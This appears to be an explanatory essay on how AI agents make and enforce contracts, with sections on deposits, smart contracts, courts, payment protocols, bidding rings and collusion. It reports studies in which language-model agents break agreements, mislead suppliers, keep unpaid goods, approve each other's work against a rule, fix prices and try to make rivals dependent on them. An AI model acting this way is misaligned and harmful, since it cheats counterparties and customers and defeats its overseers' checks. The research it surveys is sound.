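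The hold-up experiment by Yao and colleagues supports this. Their binding option gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol a reason to spend money first and collect later, much as a point contract does for P-Red, and every seller responded to it. The researchers then changed the numbers to check that the sellers weren't just following a rule such as "invest when there is an option". The new price made investing unprofitable in 185 games, and sellers declined to invest in 184 of them. Buyers also refused every fixed-price contract that would have given the seller no reason to adapt the product and lost the buyer money. GPT-4.1, by contrast, signed every point contract it negotiated.

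Models like these would probably cover a tile for 13 points if they played as P-Red. But the game Yao and colleagues used has only a few moves, and the researchers wrote the contracts. In CT-Bench, players must draft the terms themselves and then carry them out over many turns. The result therefore shows that newer models understand what a payment is for, but not that they would negotiate the right one.

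*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well fairly recent models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) draft contracts and carry them out. A customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract in plain English, then alternated between weeks of payment and weeks of production. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and 84.9% of the contracts benefited both sides. Most of the problems came from uncertainty about prices, spoilage and delivery losses. When these varied little or not at all, all nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, but in the two most unpredictable settings, only three and seven of the nine did. The models added clauses for what should happen if something went wrong only when prompted, and those clauses helped little. CT-Bench has no such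 uncertainty, so newer models could do well on it and still write poor contracts for less predictable work.

Nothing enforced these catering contracts, and the models often broke them. Sajja and colleagues had each model carry out prepared contracts with a programmed partner that complied as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in between 16% and 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, and as the customer it typically withheld the last payment after the supplier had delivered everything. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the violations, but telling the models not to break them first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

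The customer who withholds the last payment is in the same position as P-Blue after it has crossed the red tile. In CT-Bench, the software deducts the points whether or not P-Blue is still willing to give them up. A more capable model playing P-Blue would see the value of P-Red's help more clearly than GPT-4.1 does, but it would also see that, without the software, it wouldn't have to give up any points in return.

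## What makes a contract between AI agents binding, and which contracts should not be enforced?

Deployed agents usually have no software like CT-Bench's to collect what they owe each other, and some break agreed terms when nothing stops them. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, while running simulated vending-machine businesses, Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. To bind agents like these, a person or system must be able to check whether the help arrived and transfer the money.

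### Whose money is it?

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a transfer changes a number that the training program feeds to the agent. The programmer controls that number, so enforcement takes no extra effort. Deployed agents, however, transfer money that belongs to a person or firm, so if agent A withholds the data and incurs a fine, A's owner pays it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no utility from being paid. A fine therefore influences an agent only to the extent that its training or instructions make it look after its owner's money.

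Even a direct penalty in points can fail to stop agents from breaking a rule. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents checked each other's work, and the rule let them approve it only based on the other agent's complete log. The logs were always too long for the message channel, so the rule required a rejection every time, but the reward favoured approval. Once a pair had started approving each other's work, Cahyono deducted 10 points for each improper approval, which cancelled the reward for a correct verdict. The table shows how often both agents still approved.

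| Model | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with a message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty ran for only four episodes, so the agents had little time to work out what it was for. Still, a fine that a language model sees only as a lower balance seems a weak deterrent, and a contract should at least make clear to the agent why it is being fined.

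Owners can also replace the model or rewrite its instructions after signing, so binding the owner's money is safer than relying on the agent to stay the same.

### Deposits and smart contracts

A deposit takes the money out of the owner's control before anyone acts. In the dataset example, B gives a third party 7 units, which go to A on delivery. The third party has to recognise a proper delivery, and A may need to leave a deposit too if it can pass off an empty file as data. A ends up with 7 − 4 = 3 if it delivers honestly. If the third party spots an empty file half the time, A expects 3.5 from cheating without a deposit, so a deposit of just over 1 that A forfeits when caught is enough to keep it honest. If the third party spots one empty file in five, A expects 5.6 from cheating without a deposit, and the deposit has to exceed 13, which is more than the data is worth to B and may be more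 than A has.

The third party can also take a bribe or disappear with the money. People have used escrow for centuries, but the evidence on AI agents comes mostly from experiments. Cahyono cites one in which embodied agents colluded less because they lost a deposit when caught.

A smart contract replaces the third party with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that none can alter it alone. The program holds the money and releases it when a coded condition is met. It can check that a payment arrived or that a file matches an agreed digital fingerprint, but it depends on someone to report whether the data is any good. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that even a perfectly credible commitment fails if its inputs don't reflect the true state of the world.

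The operators of the ledger may also cheat. Whoever decides the order of transactions sees them before they take effect. If an agent places a large order that will push up a price, the operator can buy just before it and sell just after. Operators may also leave out a rival's commitment. Most systems rely on catching and fining such behaviour, which fails when cheating once earns more than the fine. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which somebody exploited this kind of gap between gain and fine and caused a loss of $20 million. Trading bots nevertheless use smart contracts for very large sums, so these contracts are the best-tested way to bind software without a court.

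### Secure hardware and readable code

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, and others can check that statement remotely. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports that this protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. Proving mathematically that a model ran as claimed is far slower. In 2023, Sun and colleagues put the slowdown at 10 to 20 times for a model the size of GPT-2, which was small even then.

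B may want to inspect the dataset before paying, but once B has seen the data, B may no longer need to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Sealed hardware would help because B's agent could examine the data inside the sealed area, which would delete everything if the two sides didn't agree on a deal. This is close to the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton imagined. However, the hardware only shows which program ran, not whether the agent was well designed. Attackers have also extracted secrets from such chips by measuring how long operations take and observing which parts of memory a program uses.

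Knowing which program is running is less useful when nobody can predict what it will do. The programs in Tennenholtz's and Oesterheld's results are a few lines long, while a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä compares the problem to studying a nematode whose 302 neurons researchers have mapped but still mostly don't understand. An agent could also set something up outside itself before letting others inspect it.

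Leskelä considers two alternatives for much more advanced systems. The agents could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power, which would judge whether each agent meant to keep its word. That makes sense only if the extra deals are worth more than the arbitrator's upkeep. They could also rely on intermediaries. For example, an agent that shares components with one party and has a long history with another can vouch for each to the other.

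### Courts and reputations

Courts act on an agent's owner, so they don't need to understand the agent. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

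Cases are harder when an agent does something its owner never wanted. Shahidi and colleagues describe who should pay as contested. It could be the person who delegated the decision, somebody who relied on the agent's output, or the firm that built or deployed the agent. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive extends to software and its updates, but it covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so it wouldn't compensate B for a dataset that never arrived.

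Courts need evidence of what the agents agreed and what happened next, and a lawsuit costs far more than most deals between agents are worth. Courts may also refuse to enforce some terms that the theory relies on. In common-law countries, they generally won't enforce a fine that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Several of the theorems rely on such fines, since they let agents promise any sum large enough to deter a breach.

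Reputation is cheaper, but Schlegel and Sun note that it requires accurate monitoring and patient players. It also requires stable identities, which agents may lack, so Shahidi and colleagues propose attaching reputations to verified identities. A firm's record would then follow its agents. This would give an established seller a reason to deliver, but it would not give one to an owner who plans to leave the market after one large deal.

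### How agents pay in 2026

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Debuts Payments Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, Mastercard and Visa chair one of the alliance's two working groups on agents, and CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the other. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* still described adoption as "early pilots".

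AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* mainly addresses whether the user authorised a purchase. Users can approve the final order themselves or let the agent buy alone within limits, such as running shoes for under $80.

1. The user signs the limits on a screen that a language model must not control. The signed limits include the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agent finds a pair of shoes, and the shop signs the exact order.
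3. The agent signs the order and the payment with its own key and sends them along with the user's limits.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, checks the order for the shop and the payment for the card provider or other payment firm.
5. Both return signed receipts.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. For instance, the agent must not reuse the same limits for another purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. If there is a dispute, the signed limits, orders and receipts show what the user and each firm approved.

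These records would show that B's owner authorised a payment of 7 for the data. But AP2 doesn't specify how to settle a dispute, and it doesn't cover cases where one shopping agent delegates a purchase to another. A record of the order also doesn't prove that the data works. The protocol therefore provides good evidence for a payment contract, but someone else still has to hold the money until they have judged the delivery.

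Some payments need hardly any enforcement. Shahidi and colleagues describe how Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. The site bears the cost of the extra traffic and the agent gains from the content, much like A and B. An agent that doesn't pay doesn't get the page, so neither side has to rely on a promise.

Shahidi and colleagues expect contracting to become cheaper because software would negotiate, draft and check compliance at very low cost. Mechanisms that had existed only in economic theory could then become practical. This is plausible for the parts of contracting that involve handling information. An agent could read every delivery log and pursue a claim over 7 units that no human would bother with. But the other side can produce excuses and false claims just as easily. Shahidi and colleagues warn of a similar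 problem in hiring, where AI-written applications can flood employers and make good candidates harder to find.

### What the terms leave out

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle every case that could matter. The agreement between A and B may require "a cleaned dataset" without specifying what happens if a new privacy law forbids B from using half the columns. Easy drafting helps agents cover the cases they can foresee, but not those that nobody thought of or that no enforcer can verify. Schlegel and Sun link incomplete contracts to the hold-up problem.

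When circumstances change, both sides may want to renegotiate. Suppose A has agreed to deliver to B for 7 and to pay a fine of 20 if it doesn't, and its cost then rises from 4 to 12. Delivery would leave A with −5 and B with 3, a joint loss of 2. If A instead pays B 4 to cancel the contract, A ends up with −4 and B with 4, so both are better off.

The same freedom can weaken a commitment. Suppose B has paid A in advance, and a third party will destroy a deposit of 6 that belongs to A unless A delivers. Delivery costs A 4, so A should deliver. But once A has refused, destroying the deposit helps nobody. B may agree to cancel the contract if A gives it half the deposit, and A then loses only 3. If A expects this, it doesn't deliver. If the contract instead awards the deposit to B, B has no reason to settle for less than the full 6. Contracts in which payments sum to zero have this advantage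 because the parties can't both gain by cancelling a fine that one owes the other.

AI agents may make this problem worse because they can keep many negotiations going for a long time with little effort. An unalterable smart contract would prevent renegotiation, but in the earlier example it would also have forced A to choose between the wasteful delivery and the fine.

### Efficient for the signers, bad for everyone else

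Every efficiency result so far counts only the players' rewards. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes collusion as a case where cooperation itself is socially undesirable. Side payments can make such cooperation work, as in a bidding ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete.

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 80 and 60. The seller has no other use for it and will accept any price of 20 or more. In an open auction, the price rises to about 80, where the bidder who values it at 80 drops out. If the bidder who values it at 100 pays each of the others 20 to stay out, it can buy the painting for 20.

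| | Without the ring | With the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Seller | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The contract raises the bidders' joint reward from 20 to 80, so it is efficient for those who sign it. But it doesn't raise the total reward of the bidders and the seller, because the same bidder gets the painting and the seller loses the 60 that the bidders gain. By contrast, B's payment for the dataset raises the total by 6 and hurts nobody outside the deal.

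The ring's need for enforcement depends on the type of auction. In an open auction, bidder 2 gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because bidder 1 will outbid it anyway. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, bidder 1 bids 20, and bidder 2 can secretly bid 21 and gain 59, which is more than its payment of 20. The ring would then need an enforceable fine of more than 39. So a tool that binds A to deliver data can also hold together a ring that would otherwise collapse.

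### Do language-model agents collude?

AI agents often collude when they can talk to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which mainly used GPT-4.1, agents colluded sooner and more strongly when under pressure to make more profit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, didn't collude in the vending business, so the behaviour varies between models.

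These cartels can be short-lived. Reece (2026) recounts a vending test in which the agents bought drinks for $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15. As soon as they had agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14 to attract their customers. An enforceable fine would have removed the incentive to undercut and kept the price up, at the customers' expense.

High prices don't necessarily mean anyone is enforcing a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for enforcement by copying a running market and forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that punishes will cut its own price sharply in the next period. A rival that only maximises its current profit also cuts its price, but only by 29% to 44% as much. Of nine prompted language-model agents, only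 GPT-5.2 punished. It matched cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like prices. Others priced high because they followed crude rules, such as staying near particular numbers whatever the currency.

Training can teach enforcement, though not reliably. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that kept undercutting its price, and the model learned to match the cuts. In the run they describe in most detail, two copies of the trained model played each other, earned almost the full monopoly profit, and punished each other's price cuts. Only four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced high prices this way. Copies trained against a rival that always matched their last price earned the same profit but did not punish price cuts.

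*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier, contrary evidence that pricing agents wrote about avoiding price wars and moved their prices as if they expected retaliation. Tran and Yu object that prices also move together when firms respond only to current profits, and that a model's written reasoning may not drive its actions. Their forced price cuts are a more direct test. Customers pay the same high price either way, though, so the difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

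Many models are also willing to join an alliance against others. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a private channel or secret hints to share with one partner, and told them that this was unfair to the other players. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When the offer did not mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

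### Threats and races to commit

Commitment devices also make threats more effective, as Leskelä points out. B's threat to wipe the shared log was empty because carrying it out would cost B 5. But B could sign a contract with an outsider to pay 100 if A refuses to send the data and B doesn't wipe the log. Wiping the log would then cost B less than keeping it, so the threat would become credible. A judge would probably refuse to enforce that contract, but a smart contract would collect the 100 automatically.

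Agent A can protect itself by committing first to refuse agent B's demands, whatever B threatens. If B learns of this in time, the threat is pointless. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, perhaps before it knows much about the situation. Suppose two agents can share 10 units. If neither commits, they split the units equally. If one commits to taking 8, the other accepts 2. If both commit to taking 8, they get nothing.

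| | Other agent waits | Other agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 2 |
| Commit | 8 | 0 |

The table shows one agent's payoff. If the agents decide at the same time and use the same strategy, each commits with 60% probability in equilibrium. Against an agent that does this, committing gives an average of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and waiting gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. Both agents commit 36% of the time, so they lose an average of 3.6 of the 10 units.

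Agents might also compete to be the only one whose commitment counts. In the contract theorem for learning agents, whoever proposes the terms can keep the whole surplus. Sun and colleagues expect deployed agents to compete for that role, for instance by flooding the network so the mediator never receives the others' commitments.

An agent can also improve its bargaining position by making another agent dependent on it. In one vending simulation, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". P-Blue is dependent because of the layout of a CT-Bench board, but in a market, a strong agent may be able to create dependence through a series of contracts that each look attractive to the weaker agent at signing.

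### Four remedies and their limits

European Union competition law already makes price-fixing contracts void, and courts in many countries won't uphold terms signed under duress. Voiding a bidding ring's contract removes the fine that would deter members of a sealed-bid ring from breaking their agreement. It does much less against a ring in an open auction, which hardly needs the fine, or against agents whose pricing habits keep prices high without any agreement. A smart contract can also pay out before a court hears about it, in which case the court would have to order the agents' owners to return the money.

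Caps on payments limit how much a strong agent can extract and how large a penalty an agent can impose on itself for backing down. A user's spending limit in AP2 can serve as a simple cap. But a cap also blocks useful deals, as it did on CT-Bench boards where P-Blue needed help with four tiles. Agents could get around a cap by splitting one large payment into several small ones or by using several identities.

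Disclosure would let regulators or affected outsiders see the contracts. A seller who knew about the ring could raise the minimum price or cancel the auction. But publishing contracts also reveals private information, and cartel members can use published prices to check on each other. Asking the agents to recognise and reject harmful deals seems unreliable, given how much the wording of the offer mattered in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment. Cahyono cites a study of simulated markets in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when the researchers enforced it.

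Operators who discover collusion might also replace one of the agents, but that may not be enough. In Cahyono's experiment, when improper approvals were still rewarded, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs after a new agent of a different model replaced one of the agents. Enlarging the message channel so that complete logs fit through it worked. The agents could then follow the rule, and they accepted at most 2 of 45 deliberately faulty pieces of work per model.

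A right to refuse would protect P-Red from a contract that pays it less than its help costs. A dependent agent such as P-Blue would get less protection, because it scores nothing if it turns down a harsh offer. A threatened agent would get even less, because refusing triggers the harm. The right also covers only the parties to the contract, so it would not help the seller of the painting, who loses 60 through an agreement it was never asked to sign. Giving every affected outsider a veto would solve that problem, but each outsider could then demand payment for letting a harmless deal go ahead.
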